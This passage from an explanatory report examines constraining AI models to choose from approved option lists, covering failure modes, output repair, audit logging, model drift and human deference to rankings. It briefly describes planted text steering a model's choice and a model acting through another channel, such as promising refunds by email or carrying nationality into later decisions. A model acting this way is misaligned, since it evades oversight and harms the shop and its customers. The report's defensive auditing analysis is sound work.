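| 5 | 96.3% | 92% | 67% |
| 10 | 98.3% | 95% | 50% |

Longer lists helped Jev but harmed Laya, a small open model, which rejected nearly half of the ten-option lists that contained the right answer. The effect reversed on requests that matched none of the 150 intentions. Jev chose "none" for 84% of these requests with two options and 75% with ten, while Laya improved from 83% to 99%. The best list length therefore depends on the model and on how many requests match none of the intentions.

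### When another model writes the options

Some tasks have no natural list of options. A robot arm, for example, can move to countless positions, so a general list of movements may leave out the one it needs. In *Learning to Formalize*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Jev control a simulated arm in 200 attempts at household-style tasks, such as moving blocks. Jev succeeded in 11% of attempts when it chose from up to 34 generic movements, and in 46.5% when it chose from three specific target positions that the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote at each step.

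DeepSeek is a large model, and calling it at every step takes time. Pei and colleagues therefore trained two much smaller models on 36,453 examples of its lists. In a second test, with 1,011 tasks, a 27-billion-parameter decision model made the choices:

| Source of the options | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Small model (1.7 billion parameters), before training | 4.5% |
| The same model, after training | 52.1% |
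| Larger small model (4 billion parameters), after training | 52.6% |
| Fixed list of generic movements | 29.3% |
| No list: a 27-billion-parameter language model writes the action | 31.8% |

The smaller trained model and the decision model together took 1.8 seconds per decision, half the time taken by the language model that wrote its own actions. The jump from 4.5% overstates how much the proposed options improved, since the untrained model often failed to produce a valid list. The decision model can't make up for a list that consistently omits the right movement. Neither trained model completed any of the 29 drawer-closing tasks, although the untrained 4-billion-parameter model had completed 14.

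These results show that a good list matters, but not how much the chooser adds. Pei and colleagues didn't test a program that always picks the first option or picks one at random. If either did nearly as well as the chooser, the model writing the list would in effect be making the decision.

The constraint becomes very weak when the same model writes the options and ranks them, because the agent, in the terms of delegation theory, then sets its own limits. Suppose a model reads a complaint, writes three remedies and ranks them. If it would have proposed a €500 refund in a free-form answer, it can list that refund and rank it first. The software can truthfully report that the model chose a listed option, but the possible results are the same as if the model had written its answer freely.

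Lu and Wu's study illustrates why the chooser should be independent of the search that builds the list. They built a program that ranked all 150 intentions by matching words and rejected any list that lacked its top-ranked one. It rejected 82.3% of the lists that were assembled separately without the right answer. It rejected none of the lists from the word-matching search, because that search used the same ranking and always included the top-ranked intention. Two language models with similar training could share some, though not all, of their blind spots.

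Using a different model to choose helps only if the list contains a better alternative or a usable fallback. Checking the options separately is a stronger protection. Pei and colleagues' software checks that each position is valid and within bounds, but this doesn't show that moving there is useful or safe. For the shop, code could at least reject any remedy above the refund limit before the second model sees it.

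### The power to set the agenda

Political economists have studied what happens when one party writes the options and another can only choose among them. In the late 1970s, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed votes on public spending in which officials propose a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fixed level, called the reversion.

Suppose the deciding voter wants a school budget of $10 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the reversion, the budget that applies when a proposal fails, is $7 million, she will accept anything up to $13 million. If it is $4 million, she will accept up to $16 million. She accepts proposals up to 2m − r, where m is the budget she wants and r is a reversion below it. Officials who want to spend as much as possible can therefore get a larger budget when the reversion is worse for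 her. They largely determine the result, even though the voter chooses freely and correctly each time.

A fallback option serves as the reversion, the outcome that applies when the listed options are rejected. If a shop lists only "€5 voucher" and "no action" for a cracked lamp, even a perfectly fair model will choose the voucher. Better ranking won't help the customer, but adding "escalate" will if the employee can offer more than the voucher. A fallback that can't lead to a better outcome leaves the author of the list with as much power as having no fallback.

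Final-offer arbitration restricts the chooser in a similar way, but two parties with opposing interests supply the options. Baseball in North America has used it for salary disputes since the 1970s. The player and the club each name a figure, and the arbitrators must pick one of the two rather than a figure in between. If the player asks for $6 million, the club offers $4 million and the arbitrators think $5.2 million is fair, they should pick $6 million because it is closer. If the club had offered $4.8 million, it would have won. Each side therefore has a reason to make a moderate offer, although the result may still differ from what the arbitrators think is fair.

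A shop could borrow this idea by having the customer and its own staff each propose a remedy. Code would check that both are acceptable, and the model would then choose between them. If the same language model wrote both proposals, though, they might not reflect the opposing interests that encourage moderation in baseball.

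## How do such constraints fail in practice?

In their 2024 household simulation, Merz Hoffmeister and colleagues told a language model at the start and end of each prompt to pick an action from a list. The model sometimes picked an action that wasn't on the list. Their program detected the error and resent the prompt with a note urging the model to read the instruction carefully, which often worked.

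That model broke the rule that a model may return only an identifier from the list. The constraint's other rules can also fail, and those failures are harder to notice because the final output still looks valid.

### How often models leave the list

Most of the measurements come from search, where researchers have asked models to write out whole rankings since 2023. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* counted errors over 97 queries, each with 100 passages given to the model in overlapping groups. GPT-3.5 left out passages 153 times and repeated them 14 times. GPT-4 left out passages once and never repeated any, but it refused to rank 11 times.

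In 2025, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues measured the same errors in newer models. The last column below gives the average quality of the final rankings over five test sets, scored from 0 to 100 on how well they place relevant passages in the top ten.

| Model | Valid replies | Passage missing | Passage repeated | Wrong format | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, standard prompt | 63.4% | 28.2% | 0.1% | 8.3% | 61.1 |
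| GPT-4o mini, another prompt | 22.8% | 75.7% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.2% | 0.0% | 26.4% | 2.4% | 55.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96.6% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 61.1 |
| RankVicuna, trained for ranking | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.1 |

Changing the prompt raised the share of GPT-4o mini's replies that omitted passages from 28% to 76%, but barely affected the quality of its rankings. Quality held up partly because software completed the faulty replies, and partly because the quality measure ignores everything below tenth place, where an omitted passage usually ends up. A developer who tracked only ranking quality would not notice that three-quarters of the replies were incomplete. RankVicuna never broke the format, but it ranked worse than GPT-4o mini did with either prompt.

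Longer lists cause more errors, even with recent models. In *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification*, Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B, a model that reads images as well as text, rank photos by how likely each was to show the same person as a given photo. If a ranking was invalid, the model received a description of the problem and up to two more attempts. In the scenario with the most errors, 0.2% of rankings with six candidates became valid only after a retry, as did 8.9% with 20 and 32.0% with 40. Another 2.6% of the 40-candidate rankings never became valid. Error rates also depend on the model. In a test with at most six candidates, a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, needed retries to produce a valid ranking in 6.8% of cases, compared with 0.2% for Qwen3.6-27B.

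Models can also invent options. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave three models a table of gene measurements and asked them to rank genes using only that table. Over ten runs, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 named only genes in the table, while Claude Opus 4.5 named 20 per run that were not in it. Claude also found none of the right genes in three other tasks based on the table, so it may not have been reading the table properly. The result is therefore a poor guide to how often it invents options. The invented names recurred from run to run, so a program that used agreement between runs to judge reliability would have accepted them. Asking again would probably have produced the same names.

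### When the software picks the winner

Code can reject an invalid reply, but many programs repair it instead. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues' software deletes any extra text, such as justifications, then removes all but the first mention of each identifier. Finally, it adds any missing identifiers at the end in their original order. The output is always a complete ranking, so the ranking alone doesn't show which parts came from the model.

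This is a reasonable way to keep a search engine running, but it can put an omitted option at a serious disadvantage. Suppose an employer's software ranks 100 applicants with the sliding window described earlier, so only the top ten in each group of 20 go on to the next window. If the model leaves out an applicant, the software puts her last in her window. No later call in that pass compares her with anyone, so she can't reach the first ten places. GPT-4o mini has an omission rate of 28% per reply, and ranking each list takes nine replies. If the errors were independent, about 95% of lists would have at least one omission.

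Software that repairs incomplete rankings can turn a refusal into a ranking. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* reports some refusals in which the model's output was that none of the passages was directly relevant. The paper's software adds missing passages in their original order, so if a refusal names no passages, the software returns the search engine's order and treats the first result as the best match. Developers need a separate rule for refusals, as they do for ties and low confidence.

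A fallback rule set in advance can decide the result instead of the model. In one version of Dominguez-Dager and colleagues' system, two specialised programs search for the person, and the software consults the language model only when they disagree about the best match. If the model's ranking is still invalid after two corrections, the software uses the ranking from SapiensID, one of the two programs that disagreed. This happened in less than 1% of the disagreements.

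In *ListT5*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a model to read five passages at a time and write their numbers from least to most relevant. They found that this worked better than starting with the most relevant passage. If the program can't parse a reply, it keeps the passages in their original order. Yoon and colleagues report that the trained model almost always writes a valid reply, so this probably had little effect on their results. However, the groups of five form a knockout tournament. In its simplest version, only one passage from each group advances, so a single failed reply can eliminate four passages from the contest for first place without any comparison.

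Repairing an incomplete ranking can change which option is carried out. In an invented example, a shop lists its remedies in the order refund, replace, escalate, ask for more information. It asks the model to order them from worst to best and carries out the last one. The model replies "ask for more information, refund, replace", omitting "escalate". If the software repairs the ranking by adding the missing option at the end, the shop escalates instead of replacing.

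| What the program does with the reply | Order it then uses, worst to best | Remedy carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the missing option at the end | ask for more information, refund, replace, escalate | escalate |
| Adds the missing option at the start | escalate, ask for more information, refund, replace | replace |
| Returns to the original order | refund, replace, escalate, ask for more information | ask for more information |
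| Returns to the original order, but treats it as best first | ask for more information, escalate, replace, refund | refund |
| Rejects the reply | none | none; an employee decides |

The model gives the same reply in every row, yet each of the four remedies wins once. Adding missing options to the end of a ranking is fairly harmless when the best option comes first. Here the best option comes last, so the only remedy the model didn't mention wins. A developer who copied this repair from a program that ranks best first would see no error message.

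A program can also replace an unrecognised answer with the most similar option. Suppose the model answers "return", meaning the customer should send the lamp back for inspection. A program that compares spellings would pick "refund", which differs by three letters, and the shop would pay before anyone had inspected the lamp. A program that compares meanings might pick "ask for more information" instead, but the decision would still be made by the matching program rather than the model.

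*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) avoids such repairs. It asked models to rank 140 items and excluded every run whose ranking had the wrong length or contained repeated, invented or missing items. A shop can't simply exclude failed runs, because it still has to handle the customer's case. It can ask the model again a limited number of times and, if the ranking is still invalid, send the case to an employee.

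### Listed actions that go wrong

A valid choice can also fail because whoever approved the option didn't foresee how it would work in a particular situation. In Merz Hoffmeister and colleagues' simulation, the robot could walk to the refrigerator and open it. Both actions seem harmless, but the robot's stopping point didn't depend on where it would need to stand afterwards, so the open door could block its view of the food.

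The robot also got stuck repeating permitted actions. It failed in 23 of 200 attempts at four household tasks, and many of those failures were loops that ran until the 100-action limit. Checking each choice against the list could not have stopped a loop, because every action in the loop was on the list. To stop a loop, code would have to count repetitions or remove an action from the list after it failed several times.

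Merz Hoffmeister and colleagues suspect that the loops would be less common if the model kept one continuous conversation instead of starting a new one for each decision. That would tell the model more about the results of its actions, which conflicts with the rule against feeding results back to it. The rule protects later choices from errors in earlier results, which can mislead a model as an outdated summary misled Jev. Text planted in the case material or in the options can also change which listed option the model chooses.

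A model can choose badly even when its input is accurate. In one of Dominguez-Dager and colleagues' examples, the language model treated long hair as a sign that a person was a woman and moved the correct photos from second, third and fourth place to ninth, tenth and eleventh. The ranking was complete and contained only listed photos, so it would have passed a format check.

### Explanations, blanks and other tools

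The model can also influence the outcome through text that accompanies its choice. Merz Hoffmeister and colleagues asked for an explanation with each action. In their sample reply, the task was to put an apple in the refrigerator, and the model chose a listed action, walking to the refrigerator. Its explanation was that the apple was there according to the prompt, apparently because it had treated the goal as a fact. The program extracted only the action, so the false explanation had no effect on that step, but a person who relied on it might have looked for the apple in the wrong place.

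A model can change the result without changing the ranking, and this risk is greater when a person makes the final decision. Software can guarantee that all ten names on a recruiter's shortlist belong to real applicants and still let the model add a comment about each. If the comment beside the first name is "strong record, but may leave within a year", the recruiter may interview the second applicant instead.

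Checking that an explanation exists doesn't solve this. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* flags a run if the model gives no reason for any of the 16 items it placed at the extremes of its ranking, but a false reason can pass that check. An employer could leave out the comments, or have code write them from verified facts, such as an applicant's years of experience.

Blanks give the model more direct influence over the action, because what it writes becomes part of that action. The model can get an identifier wrong when it has no list to copy from. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on matching medical phrases to standard numerical codes. When the models had no search step for looking up codes, 18% to 54% of the codes they produced were invalid.

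Those codes end in a check digit calculated from the other digits. In most of the tests, this digit was wrong in more than 99% of the invalid codes, so a simple program could have caught nearly all of them, though not a valid code for the wrong condition. An official list of codes existed, but the system hadn't given the model options to choose from, so the first rule of the constraint was broken before the model read the case. If a shop's refund template needs an order number, software should copy it from the customer's record rather than let the model write it.

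The model may also have access to tools that the option list doesn't cover. If the model that selects the remedy can also send email, it could select "escalate" and then promise the customer a refund. The record of its choice would show a permitted remedy, although the shop might now feel obliged to pay. In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the model used a less obvious channel, passing the applicant's nationality to its own later decision through the application it had rewritten.

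### Three things called a bypass

"Bypass" can mean three different failures. Strict enforcement, in which software blocks or rejects every off-list answer, prevents only one of them.

| Failure | Example in the shop | Does strict enforcement prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model leaves the list | It answers "return", which the shop doesn't offer | Yes |
| Something irrelevant sways its choice within the list | A remark in the customer's email moves it from "replace" to "refund" | No, because both remedies are permitted |
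| It acts through another channel | It selects "escalate" and promises a refund by email | No, unless the developer also restricts the email tool |

For a full ranking, enforcement must also prevent omissions and repetitions. Liu and colleagues' two methods do this by using each identifier exactly once. If software instead repairs an invalid reply, the resulting ranking also contains only listed options, but the software, rather than the model, may have chosen which one came first.

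When something influences the model's choice among the listed options, the shop still depends on its earlier review of those options and the checks in its code. Isolated scoring and the action-selector pattern each block one source of influence, but the model still reads the customer's email. Neither measure prevents a series of individually acceptable choices from causing harm together.

Closing the other channels requires checking everything the model can write or operate. A decision model closes some of them because it can't add an explanation or fill in a free-text field, but using a general language model to write the shop's reply reopens one.

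## How can anyone check that the constraint holds?

Suppose the shop tells its customers that its model "can only choose from an approved list". An auditor can't test that statement because it doesn't specify which list it covers, for what period, or which records could prove it wrong. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that such a claim can be checked only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

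The shop could restate its claim as "In March, every remedy our software carried out without an employee was the highest-ranked option that passed our code's checks, in a complete ranking of list version 7." The shop's software records the rankings, and the payment company records the refunds. One refund that broke the rule would contradict the claim, even if other records were missing, but to support the claim, the auditor needs evidence about every remedy in March. If some records are missing and the rest contain no violation, Zhao's verdict is "undecidable".

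### Checking each output

A program can check every output, so this part needs no sampling. The pseudocode below does it for a full ranking.

```
options  = saved_list(case)     # recorded before the model ran
reply    = raw_reply(case)      # before any repair
complete = length(reply) == length(options)
           and set(reply) == set(options)

expected = "send to an employee"
if complete:
    for option in reply:        # best first
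        if passes_shop_rules(option, case):
            expected = option
            break

report complete, and executed_action(case) == expected
```

The program has to check both that a ranking has the right length and that it includes every option. If the list is A, B, C, D, the reply "A, B, B, C" has the right length but leaves out D, while "A, B, C, D, A" includes every option but repeats A. For a single choice, the program only has to check that the answer is on the list, and for scores, that each option has exactly one number.

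The check must use the raw reply, because every ranking passes once software has repaired it.

The last line compares the expected remedy with the executed action, so the auditor should take the executed action from a record that the model's own software doesn't write. The auditor should also start from the payment company's log and look for a decision behind each refund. If a refund has no decision behind it, something outside the constraint issued it.

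Zhao uses a made-up example to show why the second record matters. A firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm with an attachment. For one such email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window. The mail gateway delivered the email, but the server that issues approvals has no approval for it. An auditor with only the agent's log might have accepted the confirmation.

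If every case passes, the recorded replies were complete and the software followed them. Passing doesn't show whether the options were acceptable, or whether anything improper in the customer's message influenced their ranking.

### Sealing the list

The output check requires knowing which list the model received. Before calling the model for each case, the software should save the options with their descriptions and order, and record who or what supplied them. Otherwise somebody could add an option afterwards to make an off-list answer look valid.

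A *hash*, a short fingerprint of a file's content, makes such a change detectable. Swapping two options changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash under SHA-256, a common method. But a hash stored beside the file offers little protection, since anyone who can edit the list can also replace its hash. The shop has to give the hash to an outsider, or have a trusted service timestamp it, before the model runs.

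Handing over a hash for every parcel would be tedious. A *hash chain* reduces the work by including the previous entry's hash in each new one:

hash of entry i = H(hash of entry i − 1, content of entry i)

If someone edits entry 50 of the log, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 51. But someone who controls the whole log can recompute every later hash, and *aiAuthZ* (2026) notes that an auditor can detect this only by comparing the log with a hash kept elsewhere. *Mandato* (2026) describes a system that seals and timestamps batches of entries at intervals, so that a later check doesn't depend on trusting the operator.

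Even a perfect chain can't reveal that an action was never recorded. Zhao separates integrity, which means that nobody altered the recorded entries, from completeness, which means that every action has an entry. To check completeness, the shop needs the payment company's log.

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* used a sealed test set. Before analysing any results, Li and colleagues froze all 65,228 records in a file sealed with a hash. The records included every byte of each request, the order of the options and the right answers. Every model then received identical requests. A later audit found 98 flawed records: 42 had conflicting answers, and 56 repeated inputs from the development set. Li and colleagues left the sealed records unchanged and also calculated the results without the 98, so readers can see exactly what the correction changed. No group score moved by more than 3.5 percentage points.

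The sealed entry should contain everything that affected the decision. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues that tamper evidence is of little use if the sealed content is only a summary. For the shop, a full entry includes the customer's message, the instructions to the model, the list, the model's version, the raw reply and the version of the code that acted on it. Such entries hold personal data, which the shop may later have to delete. The system in *aiAuthZ* can erase the stored content of old entries and keep their hashes, so the chain can still be verified. An auditor could then confirm that a decision took place but could no longer rerun it.

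### Repeating before changing anything

Valid outputs reveal nothing about why the model ranked the options as it did. To learn that, a tester has to change one thing about a request and compare the answers:

| Test | Result to hope for | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the identical request | The same answer | Random variation, or a change in the service |
| Shuffle the options | The same winner | Position affects the answer |
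| Add an irrelevant option | Unchanged odds between the others | Options affect one another's scores |
| Remove the winner | The former second choice wins | The lower places in the ranking are unreliable |
| Remove every good option | The fallback option wins | The model picks a remedy even when none fits |

The first check is to repeat the same decisions, because the other results are hard to interpret without knowing how often answers change anyway. Li and colleagues gave Jev 2,783 decisions again five days after their main run, and 2,681 of the answers (96.3%) were the same. If they had shuffled the options in the second run and 5% of answers had changed, most of those changes might have had nothing to do with the order, since 3.7% changed without shuffling.

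The remaining 3.7% has several possible causes. The original requests had also contained factual questions, the service may have changed over the five days, and it doesn't always give the same answer to identical requests. In the test on banking messages by Rajput and colleagues, the baseline was only about 1%, while adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer changed Jev's top choice 15% of the time. A tester should therefore measure the baseline on the same cases and mix the repeats in with the other tests, as Rajput and colleagues did. Because their tests were mixed, a pause of about six hours when their account ran out of credit affected every test alike. Their program would also have stopped if the service had reported a different model version.

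When the same request is repeated, the baseline rate of differences can be much higher for probabilities than for choices. Rajput and colleagues sent 1,000 requests three times each, and the probabilities differed between repeats for 39.5% of the requests. If an answer is close to the shop's cutoff, a small difference can decide whether an employee reads the case, even if the top remedy stays the same.

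Noise also exaggerates the apparent effect of a change, because two noisy measurements differ even when the change did nothing. Rajput and colleagues corrected for this by running every list twice:

corrected squared shift = (shift)² − [(repeat difference, new list)² + (repeat difference, old list)²] / 2

If the noise is independent from call to call, subtracting the squared noise from the squared observed shift gives, on average, the square of the real shift. For example, if the typical observed shift in log-odds is 0.25 and noise alone would produce 0.15, the real shift is √(0.25² − 0.15²) = 0.20. Subtracting 0.15 from 0.25 would give 0.10, half the real shift.

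In the shuffle test, a household that gets the same place under two orders may still get a different place under others. Du (2026), in *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, tested whether comparing two orders reveals this instability, using two language models that ranked lists of 20 films or videos. Du fixed eight orders in advance, allowed the models to write only labels they hadn't yet used, and switched off all repair of the output, so repairs couldn't hide or create differences. How much a ranking changed between two of the orders was a poor guide to how much it changed across four others, with correlations from −0.06 to 0.28. When the four comparison orders included the original two, the correlations rose to between 0.60 and 0.72 because the two measurements shared data. A random sample of orders can still give a fair estimate of the overall flip rate.

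Removing the top-ranked option also tests whether the software enforces the constraint. If a reply still names "replace" after the shop has taken it off the list, the software is relying on the prompt alone. For the last test in the table, the remaining options should resemble good ones, since models reject obviously unsuitable options much more easily.

### Replacing the model's ranking

A shop may say that its model only advises and that its code makes the decision. The replacement test measures how much the advice matters. The tester takes past cases, swaps the model's ranking for another one, runs everything that normally follows, and counts how often the final outcome changes:

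influence = (cases where F(model's ranking) ≠ F(replacement ranking)) / (all cases)

F stands for everything between the ranking and the outcome, such as eligibility checks and refund limits. The replacement can be a random order or the default order the shop would use without a model.

Suppose the shop tests 1,000 past parcels, and its code carries out the highest-ranked remedy that passes its checks. All the figures are invented.

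| Type of case | Parcels | Outcomes changed by the default order | Expected changes with a random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one remedy passes the checks | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Two pass, and the model prefers the same one as the default | 300 | 0 | 150 |
| Two pass, and the model prefers the other one | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 250 |

The model's influence is 20% measured against the default order and 25% against a random one. If k remedies pass the checks, a random order puts each of them first equally often, so it changes the outcome with probability 1 − 1/k whatever the model preferred. The random test therefore measures how much the code lets any ranking affect the outcome, while the default test measures how often this model's ranking changed what the shop would have done anyway.

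A low score on the default test is no reason to relax the other checks. A model that always returned the default order would score 0%, yet it could still change the outcome for 500 parcels if its behaviour changed next month. The count also treats all changes alike, although 200 swaps between a refund and a replacement may matter less than one wrongly closed account, so the shop should add up the costs as well. Neither the score nor the count shows whether the model's departures from the default were improvements.

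The repeat baseline applies here too. If running the model again on the same parcels changes 1% of outcomes, the shop should report that 1% beside the 20%. It shouldn't subtract the 1% from the 20%, because random variation can move a choice towards the default as well as away from it.

The test is harder when a person makes the final decision, because a recruiter can't judge the same applicants twice as if for the first time. An employer can instead give some recruiters the model's order and others a random order of the same past applicants. Suppose each recruiter picks three of ten people to interview. If order had no effect, the person at the top of a random list would get an interview 30% of the time. If she gets one 50% of the time, position alone has added 20 percentage points, and whoever controls the order has that much influence over who gets interviewed.

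### How many trials are enough?

If the true rate of violations is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that 95% confidence still allows, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a tester sees no off-list output in n trials, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 3,000 clean trials, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.1%. At that rate, 10,000 parcels would produce about ten violations. Lowering the limit to 0.01% takes 30,000 clean trials. One violation in 3,000 trials raises the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

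The trials must be independent and resemble the cases the system will handle. Sending 100 messages 30 times each also makes 3,000 trials, but if violations depend on a message's content, the test covers only 100 independent cases, and the upper limit on the violation rate is closer to 3%. Similarly, 3,000 rankings of six options without a violation don't support a claim about rankings of 40 options, where models make far more errors.

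The calculation doesn't apply to hostile inputs, because it estimates how often violations occur among messages like those in the test, and attackers don't send typical messages. Suppose one phrase always makes the model choose a refund, and ordinary customers use it once in a million messages. A test of 3,000 ordinary messages has a 99.7% chance of missing it. Someone who knows the phrase can put it in every complaint, and the failure rate for those complaints will be 100%. Testers can look for such phrases by trying to break the system, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

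A program can reject every incomplete or off-list reply before anything acts on it. If the program is correct and nothing can bypass it, this rule holds for hostile messages as well as ordinary ones. An auditor can check both conditions by reading the code and finding out who else can send instructions to the payment system. No similar inspection can establish that a hostile message won't move the model from one listed remedy to another, so people can only test for that by sampling the model's behaviour.

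### What an outside auditor needs

An auditor needs the sealed entries, the raw replies and the payment company's log. She also needs the rules for ties, cutoffs, refusals and repairs, because different repair rules can turn the same reply into different remedies. To test the model's behaviour, she needs access to the same version of it.

If the shop runs an open model on its own computers, it can keep a copy of the model's files and record their hash, so the auditor can rerun old cases on exactly those files. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and the shop can identify it only by name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models this way. All nine gave their models dated or numbered names, but none offered outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one described in its published safety tests. Six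 had terms of service that restricted, or could plausibly restrict, benchmarking. Some services accept a "seed", a number that makes random choices repeatable, but the provider can still change the model.

Verification is technically possible. Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available. Checking a particular version of a decision model can be harder. Jev has version numbers, but Li and colleagues note that TypeSafe doesn't promise long-term support for any version. During the public beta, OpenAI's decision service was identified only by the name of its model, so Li and colleagues collected all its answers on a single day.

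Outsiders can sometimes detect a change without the provider's help. A provider could save money by sending a fraction of requests to a cheaper model, and *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that no single response would reveal this. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 services that resell access to language models. It used factual questions at the edge of each model's knowledge, where even the model's wrong answers tend to be consistent. Seven of the services gave answers that were statistically inconsistent with the model they claimed to offer.

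*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to monitor a model continuously by repeatedly requesting a single token and tracking the average log probabilities. This detected changes as small as one step of further training, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. A shop could monitor a decision model similarly by sending the same few hundred test parcels every day and comparing the probabilities, although Jev rounds its figures to two decimal places, which would hide the smallest changes. Either method can detect a change but cannot restore the old model.

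Once a hosted model is no longer available, an auditor investigating an old decision can still check the output against the list. She can also run the replacement test, because it needs only the saved rankings and the shop's code. She can no longer repeat the request, either as it was or with the options shuffled, or find out what the model would have done with a different customer message.

### An audit that went out of date

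Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how quickly this problem arises. In September 2025, Facchini tested four language models that read a startup's pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. Within each test, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. A year later, only one of the four models was still available under the same name and through the same service. The audit covers investment decisions rather than rankings, but an office that ranks households would face the same difficulty.

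That model, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, received byte-for-byte identical prompts in both years, with 5,400 calls each time. Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured had changed by more than chance would explain, though no single change was significant under the strictest test. In 2025, founders with French names received 0.30 standard deviations more money than founders with White American names, and a year later the difference had disappeared. The advantage of having attended an elite university fell from 0.47 to 0.37, and was 0.38 in another run five weeks later. The cause is unknown, partly because the 2025 records don't include the model version that the service reported with each answer.

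Facchini also read the documents of six companies that provide or host such models. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same, and the promised notice before a model's retirement ranged from nothing to six months. In the two cases where Facchini could compare the promised notice with the actual notice, the companies had promised six months and gave three. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for a year, which is longer than any of these notice periods.

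An audit of a replacement model needs more than one measurement. Among founders funded by DeepSeek's models, the gap in the amounts awarded to those from elite and other universities shrank from about €30,400 to €9,400 when a newer model replaced the old one. But the gap in how often the two groups received any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An audit of the amounts alone would have recorded an improvement. A housing office that checks only whether its model's scores are fair could miss a similar shift in who gets a flat.

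Facchini advises organisations to use a fixed model version where one exists, record which version answered each request, and keep the exact prompt and scoring rules. They should also repeat the audit whenever they receive notice that a model will change or retire. For the shop, that means rerunning its sealed test parcels on the new model while the old one is still available for comparison.

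## When does a ranking amount to the decision?

An employer receives 200 applications for one job. A model ranks them, and a recruiter reads the first 20 and invites five people to an interview. The employer can truthfully say that a person chose all five, but the ranking decided the outcome for 180 of the 195 rejected applicants, because the recruiter never read their applications.

It is less clear who decided about the other 20. The recruiter read their applications, but she also knew how the model had ranked them. Experiments can measure how much a ranking influences people. How much influence makes the ranking part of the decision is a legal question, and the answer depends on which law applies.

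### How closely people follow a recommendation

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people act as recruiters for 16 occupations. In each round, a participant saw five candidates and picked three to interview. Two were white men, two were equally qualified men who were both Asian, both Black or both Hispanic, and one was an unqualified candidate included to disguise the study's purpose. The researchers simulated the AI system's recommendations and made them neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

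Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. This happened whichever group the recommendations favoured, so the participants' own prejudices can't explain most of the effect.

The effect was smaller among participants who first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person links social groups with ideas such as high status. They became 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the usual stereotype for the job, a modest gain compared with the size of the shift.

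The participants were not professional recruiters and had little at stake. In Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), 181 professional recruiters assessed résumés with the help of algorithms of different quality. Those with the better algorithm judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one, because they put in less effort. An employer that improves its model may therefore weaken the human check on it.

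Making people think before they see an AI's answer seems to help more than explaining the answer. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that interrupted quick agreement, for instance by asking for participants' own decisions before showing the AI's. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, although participants rated the most effective ones worst. An employer could similarly hide each applicant's rank until the recruiter has written down her verdict.

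That remedy can't help an applicant whose file nobody opens. Raluca Ursu (2018) studied an experiment in which the travel site Expedia showed some users hotels in random order. Hotels placed higher got more clicks, but position didn't affect which of the clicked hotels people booked. If recruiters behave similarly, a ranking influences them mostly by determining whose files they open.

Following a recommendation can be the right choice. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 companies that used a test to screen applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often overruled the test hired people who left sooner. When a recruiter agrees with a ranking, an outsider who sees only the result can't tell whether the recruiter was careless or the ranking was right.

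### A credit score as a decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union largely prevented companies from avoiding this rule by leaving the last step to somebody else.

A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase some entries as incorrect. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection regulator in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and a court in Wiesbaden then asked the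 EU court whether producing the score could itself be the automated decision.

The EU court applied three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The court read this word broadly enough to include calculating a probability that somebody will repay.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's calculation did.
3. It must affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a score was too low, banks refused the loan in almost all cases.

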